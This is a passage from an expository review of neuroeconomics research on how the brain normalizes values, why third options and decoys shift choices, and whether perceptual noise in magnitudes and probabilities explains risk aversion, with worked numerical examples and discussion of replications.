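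The recordings also come from very few animals. They cover hundreds of neurons, but the studies of bundles, continuity, dopamine and prospect theory each used two monkeys. Schultz is an author of every monkey study described here except Imaizumi's, so other laboratories have yet to repeat most of this work.

The monkeys also had a lot of practice. Grabenhorst's monkeys trained for 18 and 24 months before recording began, and Stauffer's had more than 10,000 trials with each gamble. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that long experience may explain why their monkeys so rarely reversed a preference outright. If so, training may have helped produce the orderly preferences that researchers then found in the neurons, and a person choosing a pension for the first time may not have such orderly preferences.

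## Values that change with the other options on offer

In decision theory, a person can assign numbers to a sandwich and a house on the same scale, even if the house's number is far larger. But a neuron's firing rate has a minimum and a maximum, and it fluctuates even when nothing in the situation has changed. If a neuron used one scale for sandwiches and houses, a good sandwich and a bad one would produce almost the same rate, and the fluctuations would hide the difference.

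Sensory neurons have the same problem and solve it by adjusting to their surroundings. Webb, Glimcher and Louie, in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, give the example of a newspaper, which looks black on white both in a dark room and in bright sun, although the page reflects many times more light in the sun. It looks the same because the retina encodes light relative to the average brightness of the scene. If the brain encodes value in a similar way, the neural value of an option depends on what else is on offer.

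### Two ways to rescale

In divisive normalization, the response to one option is divided by a term that grows with the value of all the options present:

SV_i = k · V_i / (s + w · ΣV).

V_i is the option's value on its own, ΣV is the total value of everything on the menu, and SV_i is the resulting neural signal. The constant k sets the scale of the response, s determines how soon it levels off, and w is the strength of normalization. Neuroscientists first described this computation in the visual cortex. Webb and colleagues cite evidence that it also occurs in the parietal cortex of monkeys, where the response to an option falls as the number and value of the alternatives rise.

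Suppose k = 100, s = 10 and w = 1, and a shopper is choosing between snack A, worth 30, and snack B, worth 25. The shop may also offer a third snack, C. Each signal has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the shopper takes whichever snack has the highest signal when she chooses.

| Menu | Signal for A | Signal for B | Gap | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 46.2 | 38.5 | 7.7 | 86% | 14% | – |
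| A, B and C worth 5 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 7.1 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| A, B and C worth 20 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 5.9 | 78% | 19% | 3% |

The values of A and B don't change, but a better C shrinks the gap between their signals without changing the noise, so she confuses them more often. If we compare only A and B, A's signal is higher 86 per cent of the time at first, then 84 and then 80 as C improves.

Range normalization divides by the spread of values instead of their sum. A common version is

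SV_i = V_i / (1 + w · (V_max − V_min)).

Range normalization makes the opposite prediction. When C is worth 5, the values on the menu run from 5 to 30, and with w = 1 the gap between A and B is 5/26, or 0.19. When C is worth 20, the range is only 10 and the gap grows to 5/11, or 0.45. A better third option should therefore make the shopper more accurate. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (2012) attributes the influence of context on choice to limits on what neurons can encode, as the divisive theory does. We therefore can't predict from these limits alone whether a better third option will make choices more or less accurate.

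The range could also cover every option a person might encounter, not just those on the menu. Webb and colleagues point out that this version keeps neural activity within bounds but doesn't affect choices from one menu to the next, because the range stays fixed.

### Three conditions that normalization affects differently

Bernheim gave the example of a brain in which the other options rescale values without reordering them, which would guarantee that choices satisfy the weak axiom. Divisive normalization works this way. It divides the value of every option on a menu by the same number, so A's signal is higher than B's on every menu. Without noise, the shopper would take A whenever it was available and could never violate the weak axiom.

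Because of noise, she sometimes chooses B, so theorists need conditions on choice probabilities. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B should be the same on every menu that contains both. In the table, the ratio falls from 6.2 to 5.4 to 4.0. If values were fixed, Luce's condition would hold exactly with logit noise but fail with the bell-shaped noise used here. With the bell-shaped noise, however, the ratio would rise slightly as C improved, because C would draw choices from B more than from A, so the falling ratio in the table points to normalization.

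Regularity is a weaker condition, and breaking it is more serious. It means that adding an option never makes another option more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model satisfies it. Whenever B has the highest utility of three options, it also has a higher utility than A, so B can't be chosen more often from the three than from the pair. But the shopper takes B 14 per cent of the time from the pair and 16 or 19 per cent of the time when C is there too. No random utility model can produce these numbers. In the normalization model with logit noise, adding an option can only lower the best option's share, but Webb and colleagues prove that regularity fails for the second-best option at some strengths of normalization and holds at others. Their simulations suggest that it fails only in a small range of cases.

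The weak axiom also has a stochastic version, which applies to choice probabilities. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, explain that under this version, when a menu changes, an option's probability can rise by at most the probability the removed options had. If no options are removed, it cannot rise at all, which is regularity again. So the shopper's most frequent choice obeys the weak axiom, but her choice probabilities may violate the stochastic version.

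Yang and Brandenburger arrange such conditions in a hierarchy. The bottom level contains choosers who always pick the same thing from a given menu and obey the weak axiom. Choosers who satisfy Luce's condition come next and behave like certain mixtures of these consistent types. The third level allows every mixture, and the top level also allows mixtures with negative weights. With finitely many options, the top level can reproduce any choice probabilities, and it is the only level that includes a shopper who violates regularity.

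### When a third option could reverse the ranking

Normalization can reverse a ranking if the brain normalizes the features of options before adding those features up. Landry and Webb (2017) propose in *Pairwise Normalization* that people value an option by comparing it with each alternative, one feature at a time, and divisively normalizing each comparison. In a simple version, an option that scores x on a feature earns x/(x + y) when compared with a rival that scores y.

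Suppose laptop A scores 60 for speed and 30 for battery life, while laptop B scores 30 and 58. The buyer values each laptop by its share of the pair's total score on each attribute, so A gets 60/90 + 30/88 = 1.008, B gets 0.992, and the buyer prefers A. The shop then adds laptop D, which scores 15 for speed and 58 for battery life. Compared with D, A gets another 1.141, but B gets another 1.167 because it has twice D's speed score and the same battery score. The totals are now 2.149 for A and 2.159 for B, so the buyer switches to B, which violates the weak axiom even without noise.

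Marketing researchers call this pattern the asymmetric dominance effect, and D is the decoy. Landry and Webb show that their theory also predicts some cycles of preference, which would violate transitivity. A rival theory holds that people weight each feature by its range on the menu. To separate the two theories, Daviet and Webb added a second decoy inside the existing range of features (*A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, 2019). The range theory predicts that the second decoy will not change how often people choose the target relative to its competitor. But on average, people chose the target less, though individuals varied a good deal.

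Decoy effects were known from behaviour long before anyone linked them to neurons. Normalization offers an explanation for them and helps researchers choose between theories, but the case against the weak axiom did not depend on it.

### Does a poor third option spoil the choice between two good ones?

The table includes a prediction that earlier studies of behaviour had not already suggested. In 2013 Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher tested it on people and monkeys. Forty hungry volunteers first stated how much they would pay for each of 30 snacks, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. Each then chose one snack from each of 250 sets of three. Two snacks in each set came from the person's ten favourites and the third from the other twenty. As the third snack's value approached that of the other two, people became less likely to choose the one they valued most over the one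 they valued second most. The effect was even stronger in the monkeys.

Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, could not reproduce the human result. Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, describe the replication as exemplary. Gluth's team registered their plan in advance, checked with the original researchers that they were using identical code, and tested more than 100 people. The third snack's value had no effect on the choice between the other two. The team also found no effect in a comparable dataset from another laboratory, and identified a possible weakness in one of the original analyses that could have inflated the result.

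A better third snack did slow people down. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because people soon stopped looking at a poor third snack but kept looking at a good one. Gluth and colleagues explained their data with a model in which valuable items attract attention, and people are more likely to choose the item they are looking at. Summerfield and Dumbalska suggest that attention may account for part of the 2013 result in people. Attention is less likely to explain the monkey data, which Gluth's team did not challenge, because the monkeys responded about ten times faster.

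Webb, Glimcher and Louie disputed the conclusion that normalization plays no part. Their fullest case, in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, relies on a new analysis of the 2013 choices and a further experiment rather than on Gluth's data. Models with divisive normalization fitted all 10,000 choices from 2013 better than range normalization did, and better than a flexible random utility model that allowed correlated noise. In the new experiment, 30 new subjects chose from menus of two to twelve snacks, and the chance of choosing the best snack fell by about 20 per cent at the largest size. Any random utility model predicts some fall, but the normalization model, with parameters estimated from the 2013 subjects, predicted the new subjects' choices better than the rival models did, even when the rivals were fitted to the new data.

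That success is impressive, but it supports a different formula from the one in the table. Webb and colleagues replace the sum ΣV with

(ΣV^β)^(1/β).

When β is 1, this term is the ordinary sum. As β grows, it approaches the value of the best item alone. The version that predicted the new experiment so well had a β of about 26. With A worth 30 and B worth 25, adding an option worth 20 would then change the term by roughly a millionth, and the gap between A and B would hardly move. In this version, choices become noisier when the best item is more valuable, but a poor third option has almost no effect. Versions that allowed for differences between people gave a β of about 2 for the 2013 data and 4 for the new data, so the third option has some influence in them, though less than with the ordinary sum.

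The effect also varies between people. When Webb and colleagues fitted the model to each of the 40 subjects separately, normalization was significant at the 5 per cent level in 17. They argue that many of the others valued the snacks in ways that left little room for an effect, for example by valuing all their less-liked snacks about equally. This could help explain a failed replication, but they found the pattern after seeing the data, so researchers need to test it by predicting in advance who will show the effect.

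Other laboratories disagree about the direction of the effect. One team had reported that a better third option improves choices. Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018), in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, ran four experiments with 147 people and could not replicate this either. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) reports that both effects coexist in data from three sites. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) provides some causal evidence for the harmful effect, linking it to the parietal cortex, where researchers had found normalization in monkeys. The same paper acknowledges little consensus on whether a third option makes decisions worse or better.

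### The menu or the memory

In all these experiments the third option was on the screen when people chose, but its effect might have come earlier, while they were learning what the options were worth. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) separated the two possibilities in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, using a task modelled on the one Louie's monkeys performed.

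Their 98 subjects learned the values of three coloured coins, each shown as a cloud of moving dots. One coin was worth 50 or 55 dots, another 5 fewer, and the third 18 or 40. The subjects then estimated each coin's value and chose among the coins, sometimes with all three on the screen and sometimes with only two. They repeated this sequence 48 times with new values for the colours.

People gave lower estimates for the two good coins when the third was worth 40, as divisive normalization predicts. But on average, neither the third coin's value nor its presence on the screen had a detectable effect on choices between the good coins. Some people chose less accurately when the third coin was worth more, and others chose more accurately. Each person's tendency was nearly the same whether the third coin was present or absent (a correlation of about 0.9), so any effect it had was already in place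 by the end of the learning stage.

Neither kind of normalization fits both the lower estimates and the fact that the gap between the two better coins grows for some people and shrinks for others. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos propose that people remember how often each coin won when they mentally compared it with the others. A good third coin wins more of these comparisons, so both better coins win fewer and get lower estimates. Whether the gap between them grows or shrinks depends on which pairs a person compares most often. This model fitted best for 53 per cent of laboratory subjects and 65 per cent of online subjects.

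They also offer an explanation for the monkeys' results. The monkeys received juice after each choice, so they may have kept learning while they chose. When the third option was good, they would have picked it more often and had less practice with the other two, which would have made their choices less accurate even without normalization. Nobody has yet tested this on monkeys.

Values learned in one setting can also mislead people in another. In a typical experiment, a person learns to choose between A, which pays off 70 per cent of the time, and B, which pays off 50 per cent. Separately, she learns to choose between C, which also pays off 70 per cent of the time, and D, which pays off 20 per cent. When the experimenter then offers her A or C, she tends to take C, although the two are equally good. Divisive normalization can explain this if she stored each value relative to its partner, because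 A's stored value would then be 70/(70 + 50), or 0.58, and C's would be 70/(70 + 20), or 0.78.

In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) offer a simpler explanation. C is so much better than D that people soon choose it nearly every time, whereas they keep switching between A and B. If choosing an option makes people more likely to choose it again, they will favour C out of habit. The team ran nine experiments with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets with another 350. People later favoured the options they had repeated more often, and a model that combined ordinary learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices fitted the data better than every version of normalization the team tried. The model assumes only that people remember their own choices and rewards, whereas normalization assumes they know what rewards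 the alternatives would have given, which people outside the laboratory often don't know.

Repetition may do more than form a habit of choosing, however. People also gave higher valuations to the options they had repeated, so an economist who asked them what the options were worth would find the same bias. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) likewise concludes that divisive normalization is a poor account of the values people learn from rewards.

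### Neurons that adapt while preferences stay put

A change in neural coding need not change what anyone chooses. Range adaptation in the orbitofrontal cortex, for example, would distort choices between juices if the brain simply compared firing rates. Suppose juice A comes in amounts from 0 to 2 drops and juice B in amounts from 0 to 5, and each group of cells uses its full firing range. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B would each produce half the maximum response, so a monkey comparing firing rates would treat them as equal. If an experimenter then raised the limit for B to 10 drops, the monkey would demand 5 drops of B for one of A once the cells had adapted.

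*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports evidence from 220 sessions that the brain corrects for this adaptation. Halfway through each session, the experimenters doubled or halved the range of one juice. Uncorrected adaptation would have changed the exchange rate between the juices by a factor of two. On average, the rate changed by a factor of 1.006, which is not statistically different from no change.

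According to the paper, adaptation reduces mistakes even if the brain undoes it before the monkey chooses. A cell that uses its whole firing range to cover the offers at hand changes its firing rate more with each extra drop of juice, so the same noise hides less of the difference between two offers. The later correction, perhaps a change in the strength of the connections from each group of cells, need not undo this gain in precision. The paper proves that, for cells whose firing rate rises linearly with value, adapting to the range of offers earns the monkey the most juice on average.

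These cells do respond to alternatives, but not to the kind that would produce the third-option effect. Cells for one juice adapt to the other amounts of that juice on offer during the session, whereas divisive normalization depends on the other options available at the moment of choice. The best evidence for divisive normalization comes from the parietal cortex, and whether it also occurs in the frontal valuation regions is disputed. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports that it does, while the 2023 paper on reinforcement learning calls such evidence scant.

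In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) found a faster kind of rescaling in people. Fourteen subjects stated how much they would pay for single items, such as a snack or a trinket, and for bundles of two. They would pay less for a bundle than for its two items separately. Under the team's simplest formula, two items worth $4 each would be worth about $6.67 together. Each subject then made over 900 choices between an item or bundle and a fixed sum of money, in fMRI sessions over three days.

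The same frontal regions tracked the value of both items and bundles, as a common currency would require, but not on a single scale. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed an item's value relative to other items, or a bundle's relative to other bundles, more closely than it followed value in dollars. The average food item was worth $3.34 and the average food bundle $5.96, so $4 would be fairly high for an item but rather low for a bundle. Items and bundles appeared in random order, so the brain must have switched scales from one trial to the next.

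To read a dollar value from this signal, a researcher would therefore have to know which scale was in use. The experiment doesn't show that the subjects' preferences switched as well, because they never chose between an item and a bundle. They compared each item or bundle with a sum of money, which was their own median price for things of that type.

### Axioms for a normalizing chooser

If normalization is a theory of choice, economists should be able to test it on choices alone, as Gul and Pesendorfer would insist. Kai Steverson, Adam Brandenburger and Paul Glimcher worked out what it implies for choice probabilities. Webb and colleagues set out two conditions that a normalizing chooser with logit noise must satisfy:

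1. If A is more likely to be chosen than B from one menu, it is more likely to be chosen than B from every menu that contains both.
2. When the menu changes, the logarithm of the odds between two options changes by the same factor for every pair.

The second condition is weaker than Luce's, which requires the factor to be 1. Suppose the shopper has snacks worth 30, 25 and 5, and the shop adds one worth 20. With the constants used earlier, the denominator rises from 70 to 90, so every log-odds shrinks by 22 per cent. If the logit noise has a scale of 5, the odds of choosing the 30 over the 25 fall from 4.2:1 to 3.0:1, and the odds of choosing the 25 over the 5 fall from 303:1 to 85:1. An economist could test the theory with sales records. It would be false if one pair's log-odds shrank by 22 per cent and another's by 40, whatever values the shopper placed on the snacks.

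Divisive normalization and range normalization both satisfy these conditions when the noise is logit, because both divide every value on a menu by one number. To tell them apart, we have to see whether the odds between the better options shrink or grow as a poor option improves. The logit version of divisive normalization has the neatest axioms, but it fitted the 2013 snack choices worse than the versions with bell-shaped noise did. In those data, the ratio of choices between the two best snacks fell and then rose again as the third improved, and the logit version can only make it fall.

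Steverson and his co-authors also derived the model from a trade-off between avoiding mistakes and limiting the effort it takes to make choices less random. Divisive normalization strikes the best balance between the two, which suggests that the shopper's inconsistency may not be a fault in her preferences.

### Changing preferences or imperfect signals

A shopper whose choices follow the table may have preferences that depend on the menu, so that C really does reduce how much more she wants A than B. Or her preferences may be fixed at 30 and 25, and her brain may encode them with limited precision. Glimcher (2022) favours the view that inconsistent choices are a by-product of efficient coding, which conveys as much information as possible for the energy each pulse uses.

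Choices from menus can't settle the matter, because the two interpretations can be written as the same equation. In the model, A beats B when the gap between their signals exceeds the difference in noise. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

V_A − V_B > (s + w · ΣV) · (noise in B − noise in A) / k.

The values on the left are now fixed, and the noise on the right grows with the total value of the menu. Webb and colleagues note this equivalence themselves. Because of it, their statistical tests show only that choices become more variable as the menu's total value rises. Anything else with this effect, such as distraction by a tempting third snack, could produce the same test results.

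Other evidence favours fixed preferences. The ranking never reverses in the model, and the shopper's most common choice is always the snack she would pay the most for on its own. In the juice experiments, the exchange rate stayed the same even though neural coding changed. Webb and colleagues also show that if firing rates have a ceiling and the noise is fixed, stretching the signals to the ceiling produces the fewest errors of any rescaling that keeps the values in proportion.

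The efficiency argument explains the third-option effect only if the options have to share a limited total amount of firing in the brain, so that whatever C uses is unavailable to A and B. If each option's signal instead has its own ceiling, the best rescaling divides by the highest value on the menu, and a poor third option does no harm. Webb and colleagues treat the shared limit as one possibility among several.

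Decoys provide the strongest reason to say that preferences themselves depend on the menu. When adding laptop D makes a buyer switch from A to B, the switch cannot be explained by dividing every laptop's value by the same number, or by noise that leaves A ahead on average. A defender of fixed preferences would have to say that the buyer misjudges the laptops whenever D is in the shop, and would need other evidence of what she really prefers. The prices she names for each laptop alone might provide it, but naming a price is also a choice made in a particular setting, and psychologists have known for decades that the prices people name can conflict with the choices they make.

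The interpretation determines what an economist has to revise. If preferences are fixed and the signals are noisy, the economist can keep the utility function and let the error term grow with the menu. The resulting model may violate regularity, in which case it would no longer be a random utility model, but the economist could still say that the shopper is better off with A. If preferences depend on the menu, there is no single utility function to keep, and when the shopper takes A from one shop and B from another, neither choice reflects what she wants more accurately than the other.

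## Risk attitudes and errors in perceiving the options

Noise in the normalization model makes a shopper less consistent, but she still chooses the snack she values most more often than any other. Noise can also bias choices in a particular direction. When the brain has imprecise information about an amount, its best estimate is shifted towards the amounts it usually encounters, so large prizes seem smaller than they are. Some economists think this explains much of what looks like risk aversion. If they are right, someone who turns down a good gamble may have the same preferences as a risk-neutral person but misjudge what the gamble offers.

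Expected utility theory explains risk aversion by a concave utility function, but this explanation works badly for small bets. Over a range of a few dollars, any smooth utility function of wealth is almost a straight line, so people should be close to risk-neutral, but many are not. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if an expected utility maximizer always refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was, her utility function would have to curve so sharply that she would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion.

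Economists usually respond by applying utility to gains and losses instead of total wealth, as prospect theory does. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) object in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that this doesn't explain why a mind would work that way. They derive the same caution from cognitive noise, random error in how the brain represents the amounts on offer.

### How noise could produce caution

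Khaw and colleagues start from how people judge numbers at a glance. Someone who looks briefly at clouds of dots gives more variable estimates when there are more dots, and tends to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Both patterns follow if the brain records the logarithm of the number, with the same amount of noise whatever its size, and then combines this signal with prior expectations. Khaw and colleagues propose that people judge sums of money in the same way when they don't stop to calculate.

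Suppose a person can have an amount C for certain, or a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. Her brain has two signals,

r_X = log X + noise
r_C = log C + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of ν. Before seeing the offer, she expects amounts whose logarithms follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate of the logarithm of an amount is

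b · r + (1 − b) · μ, where b = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

With no noise, b is 1 and she trusts the signal completely. As the noise grows, b falls and her estimates shrink towards the prior. If σ is 0.4 and ν is 0.2, then b is 0.8. When the typical amount is $10, a signal that reads $40 gives an estimate of about $30, and one that reads $2.50 gives about $3.30. (Converting to dollars also introduces a constant factor, but it is the same for X and C and cancels out.)

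Utility in this model is linear. She takes the gamble when p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C, which in logarithms means

log p + b · r_X > b · r_C,

or

r_X − r_C > (1/b) · log(1/p).

The noise averages zero, so she accepts exactly half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/b).

At p = 0.55, this threshold is 1.82 (the ratio for a fair bet) if b is 1 and 2.11 if b is 0.8. With b at 0.8, she chooses a 55 per cent chance of $20 over a certain $10 only 42 per cent of the time, even though the gamble pays $11 on average.

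The threshold depends on the ratio of the two amounts, not their size, so the caution persists when the stakes are small. The model also explains why people often take risks to avoid losses. Someone who must choose between losing $10 and a 55 per cent chance of losing $20 tends to gamble, because the larger loss shrinks more in her estimate.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia students, each of whom made several hundred choices between a certain amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of up to four times as much. As predicted, how often the students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the possible prize to the certain amount, though the gambling rate rose a little less steeply with that ratio when the certain amount was $31.40. In an earlier experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more risk-averse as real stakes rose to hundreds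 of dollars. Khaw and colleagues can accept this, since they expect ordinary diminishing utility to matter once the sums are large.

### Taste and error can produce identical choices

A second person perceives every amount exactly but has the utility function u(x) = x^0.8. She takes the gamble when 0.55 · X^0.8 > C^0.8, so her threshold is (1/0.55)^(1/0.8), which is again 2.11. She dislikes risk and the first person misjudges amounts, but their average choices are the same at every stake.

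The two women may not be distinguishable by how consistently they choose. Someone who chose without noise would always make the same choice from the same options, but nobody is that consistent, so anyone who attributes risk aversion to taste has to add some noise too. If a random factor multiplies the second woman's expected utility for each option, and the factor varies by the right amount, she will accept every gamble exactly as often as the first woman does, and even a complete record of their choices could not separate taste from error.

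The log-coding model fitted the students' choices better than random utility models with a power utility function did. However, the random utility models added noise of a fixed size to utility, so they predicted that choices would become more consistent as the stakes rose. The students' choices barely became more consistent, so the comparison is evidence against noise of a fixed size, but not against curved utility.

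The two explanations still predict different choices. If someone worked out the expected payoffs for both women, and they trusted the arithmetic, the first would accept any gamble with a ratio above 1.82, while the second would keep refusing until the ratio reached 2.11. In the noise model, a change in ν also alters both how consistent and how cautious a person is, whereas in the taste model the two can vary independently. Researchers can therefore look for something that changes the precision of perception without obviously affecting how much a person wants money.

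### Caution in people who judge numbers less precisely

In *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*, Barretto-García and colleagues (2023) measured how precisely people perceive quantities, using a task without risk. In an fMRI scanner, 64 people judged which of two clouds of coins contained more. Outside the scanner, they chose between certain amounts and gambles with a 55 per cent chance of winning. The amounts appeared as clouds of coins in half of these choices and as numerals in the other half.

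People who were less precise at comparing clouds were more risk-averse. The correlation between precision and willingness to take risks was 0.35 when the gambles appeared as coins and 0.28 when they appeared as numerals. Precision was measured in a separate task, so the correlation can't be an artefact of estimating both quantities from the same choices. But it leaves about nine tenths of the variation in people's willingness to take risks unexplained.

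The team also used the scans to estimate how precisely each person's parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, represented numbers. Many cells there respond most to a particular number and less to others. People with more precise representations tended to be more willing to take risks when amounts were shown as coins (a correlation of 0.26). When amounts were shown as numerals, the correlation was only 0.09, which is not statistically different from zero.

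The change of display is stronger evidence than either correlation because it compares the same people under both displays. With coins, people needed a prize 2.46 times the certain amount to be indifferent, compared with 2.24 times with numerals. A taste for safe money shouldn't depend on whether the money appears as coins or digits. Even with numerals, the ratio was well above the risk-neutral 1.82. This remaining caution could come from taste or from noise that numerals don't remove.

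### The same people, both cautious and bold

In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations*, De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) varied how precisely people perceived the amounts from one choice to the next. They scanned 30 people twice, in scanners of different strengths, as they chose between a guaranteed 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55 per cent chance of a larger amount. The two amounts appeared one after the other as clouds of one-franc coins. People had to hold the first amount in memory, which should make their representation of it noisier and so pull their estimate more towards the prior.

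The effect of this depends on the stakes. Suppose the prior is centred on 15 francs, and b is 0.6 for the first amount but 0.9 for the second. The table shows a person's estimates, without the random part, for two offers in which the prize is twice the certain amount.

| Offer | Shown first | Estimate of certain amount | Estimate of prize | 55% of estimated prize | Tends to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
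| 7 francs or a chance of 14 | Prize | 7.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 | Gamble |
| 7 francs or a chance of 14 | Certain amount | 9.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | Certain amount |
| 28 francs or a chance of 56 | Prize | 26.3 | 33.1 | 18.2 | Certain amount |
| 28 francs or a chance of 56 | Certain amount | 21.8 | 49.1 | 27.0 | Gamble |

Memory raises a person's estimate of a small certain amount and lowers their estimate of a large prize, so reversing the order in which they see the options has opposite effects at small and large stakes. No fixed utility function for money can produce this pattern.

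The results fitted it. When the prize came first and the stakes were lowest, people gambled as if the prize had to be only 1.72 times the certain amount. That is slightly risk-seeking, since a risk-neutral person would need 1.82 times. At the highest stakes they needed 2.68 times. The order mattered at every level of stakes. The evidence that people were risk-seeking at low stakes is weaker, because the plausible values for that average run from about 1.5 to 2.1, a range that includes 1.82.

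De Hollander and colleagues fitted a model with separate noise for the first and second amounts, and separate priors for certain and risky ones. It predicted choices much better than simpler versions or expected utility did. But the expected utility model's predictions could not vary with the order of the amounts, so it was bound to fail here. A version whose utility curvature could change with the order would have been a harder test.

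The separate priors also bring back the identification problem. The model explains generally risk-seeking people by supposing that they expect risky prizes to be large. But the team inferred these expectations from the same choices the model is meant to explain, and a person who simply enjoyed gambling could make similar choices. To show that the expectations are real, researchers would have to change the range of prizes and see whether risk-taking changes as the model predicts. De Hollander and colleagues leave this test to future work.

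Another 58 people did a similar task with numerals. They were more risk-averse when the risky option came first, and this effect grew with the stakes. That matches the result for large clouds of coins, but there was no sign of the extra risk-taking seen with coins at small stakes. If holding the first amount in memory adds noise, the first amount should be the noisier one, but only ten of the 58 clearly showed this pattern, and five clearly showed the opposite.

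### What parietal activity adds

The team used the scans to study why one person makes different choices when given the same offer. They used activity in the right parietal cortex to estimate the first amount on each trial and the uncertainty of that estimate. The estimates were crude, with a correlation of only about 0.17 with the true amounts. But the uncertainty was informative, because the estimates were further off on trials where it was high.

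The researchers then compared trials with the same first amount and the same order but high or low neural uncertainty. When uncertainty was high, people's choices depended less on the amounts, and their indifference points were further from risk neutrality (18.5 percentage points away, compared with 16.7 when uncertainty was low). Each indifference point is expressed as the win probability at which a risk-neutral person would have the same indifference ratio, and 55 per cent is neutral. Both effects appeared in each scanner. Shrinkage towards a prior predicts that choices will be both less consistent and more biased, whereas noise added just before the response would make them less consistent without moving the indifference point.

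The shift is under two percentage points, so these fluctuations, at least as fMRI can measure them, explain only a little of anyone's risk attitude. When the team let every part of the model vary with neural uncertainty, the noise in the first amount rose as expected, but the prior for guaranteed amounts also widened. The theory doesn't easily explain this widening. A prior should reflect what a person expects before the amount appears, and it isn't clear why it would widen on trials when her parietal cortex is imprecise.

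These links are only correlations. A drowsy subject, for example, might have imprecise parietal activity and also choose carelessly. *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations* reports disrupting the number-sensitive region with magnetic pulses in 35 people. Scans confirmed that the region represented numbers less accurately afterwards, and people's choices became noisier and more risk-seeking. In the fitted model, this change comes from noisier representations of small amounts, which made those amounts seem larger.

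This is good evidence that the region contributes to choice. It is less clear evidence for this particular theory, whose original version assumes equal noise for all amounts and predicts that more noise makes people more cautious. *Reduced Risk-Taking following Disruption of the Intraparietal Sulcus* (2016) had earlier found the opposite effect, with people taking fewer risks after the same region was disrupted. A model that can place extra noise on either small or large amounts can fit both results, so the experiments would be more convincing if researchers predicted the direction of the change in advance.

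### Whether the noise is in perception

People do not misread "$20" as "$17" when a gamble is written in numerals. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise in Cognition* that sensory noise is close to zero in such cases, and that most of the inconsistency in people's choices arises later, in the computations that lead to a choice. They cite a review that found people reversed about a quarter of their choices between gambles of similar expected value.

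People were far more consistent when one gamble was better in every respect. For example, a gamble with a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10 is clearly better than one with a 10 per cent chance of £30 and a 15 per cent chance of £10. In two studies, people were inconsistent about such pairs only 2 and 5 per cent of the time. If the noise from the first example (ν = 0.2) affected each of these four amounts separately, a person would pick the worse gamble roughly one time in six.

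Khaw and colleagues distinguish an exact code for numbers, which people use for arithmetic and for simple comparisons such as $20 against $22, from an approximate sense of size, which they use for quick judgements of worth. They don't claim that people misread numerals. On this view, people see at once that one of Sanborn's gambles is better, without using the approximate sense. That is plausible, but it limits the theory to choices that people make without calculating. The Columbia experiment encouraged quick judgement by using a probability of 58 per cent and amounts that weren't round numbers.

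Sanborn and colleagues favour a different kind of noise, in which the function that turns amounts into utilities varies from one choice to the next. Someone whose utility function was more curved at some times than at others would waver between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, but she would always choose a gamble that was better than the alternative in every respect. Her behaviour looks more like a fluctuating taste for risk than like misperception.

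Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, shows that more noise leads to more shrinkage whenever the noise is symmetric and the prior is symmetric with a concave logarithm. This covers more than bell curves but excludes priors with heavy tails. Without symmetry the link can fail, and some signals may even move a person's estimate the wrong way. The distribution of amounts of money in daily life need not be symmetric, even on a log scale. Khaw and colleagues suggest that their students' curve was flatter at $31.40 because the students thought prizes above $50 less likely than a bell curve would imply.

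### Noise in probabilities

Khaw, Barretto-García, de Hollander and their colleagues all fixed the gamble's chance of winning at 55 or 58 per cent, so their experiments can't show whether people also misperceive probabilities. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that people do, and that this misperception produces the inverse-S curve of prospect theory.

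On this account, the brain represents probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1. Suppose it receives a noisy signal of 10 per cent. The true probability could be slightly lower or slightly higher, but signals from the higher probability scatter more, so the signal is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate. The best guess is therefore a little above 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, the best guess from a signal of 90 per cent is a little below 90 per cent. The ends of the scale and the person's prior also affect the estimate.

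Tong and colleagues first tested this on 86 people who judged what percentage of dots were a certain colour. They estimated people's precision without assuming how it varied across percentages, and found it was greatest near 0% and 100%. The same pattern appeared in data on lottery prices and risky choices. In a new experiment, they drew most of the percentages from two ranges. People's inferred prior came to match those ranges, while their precision remained highest near 0% and 100%.

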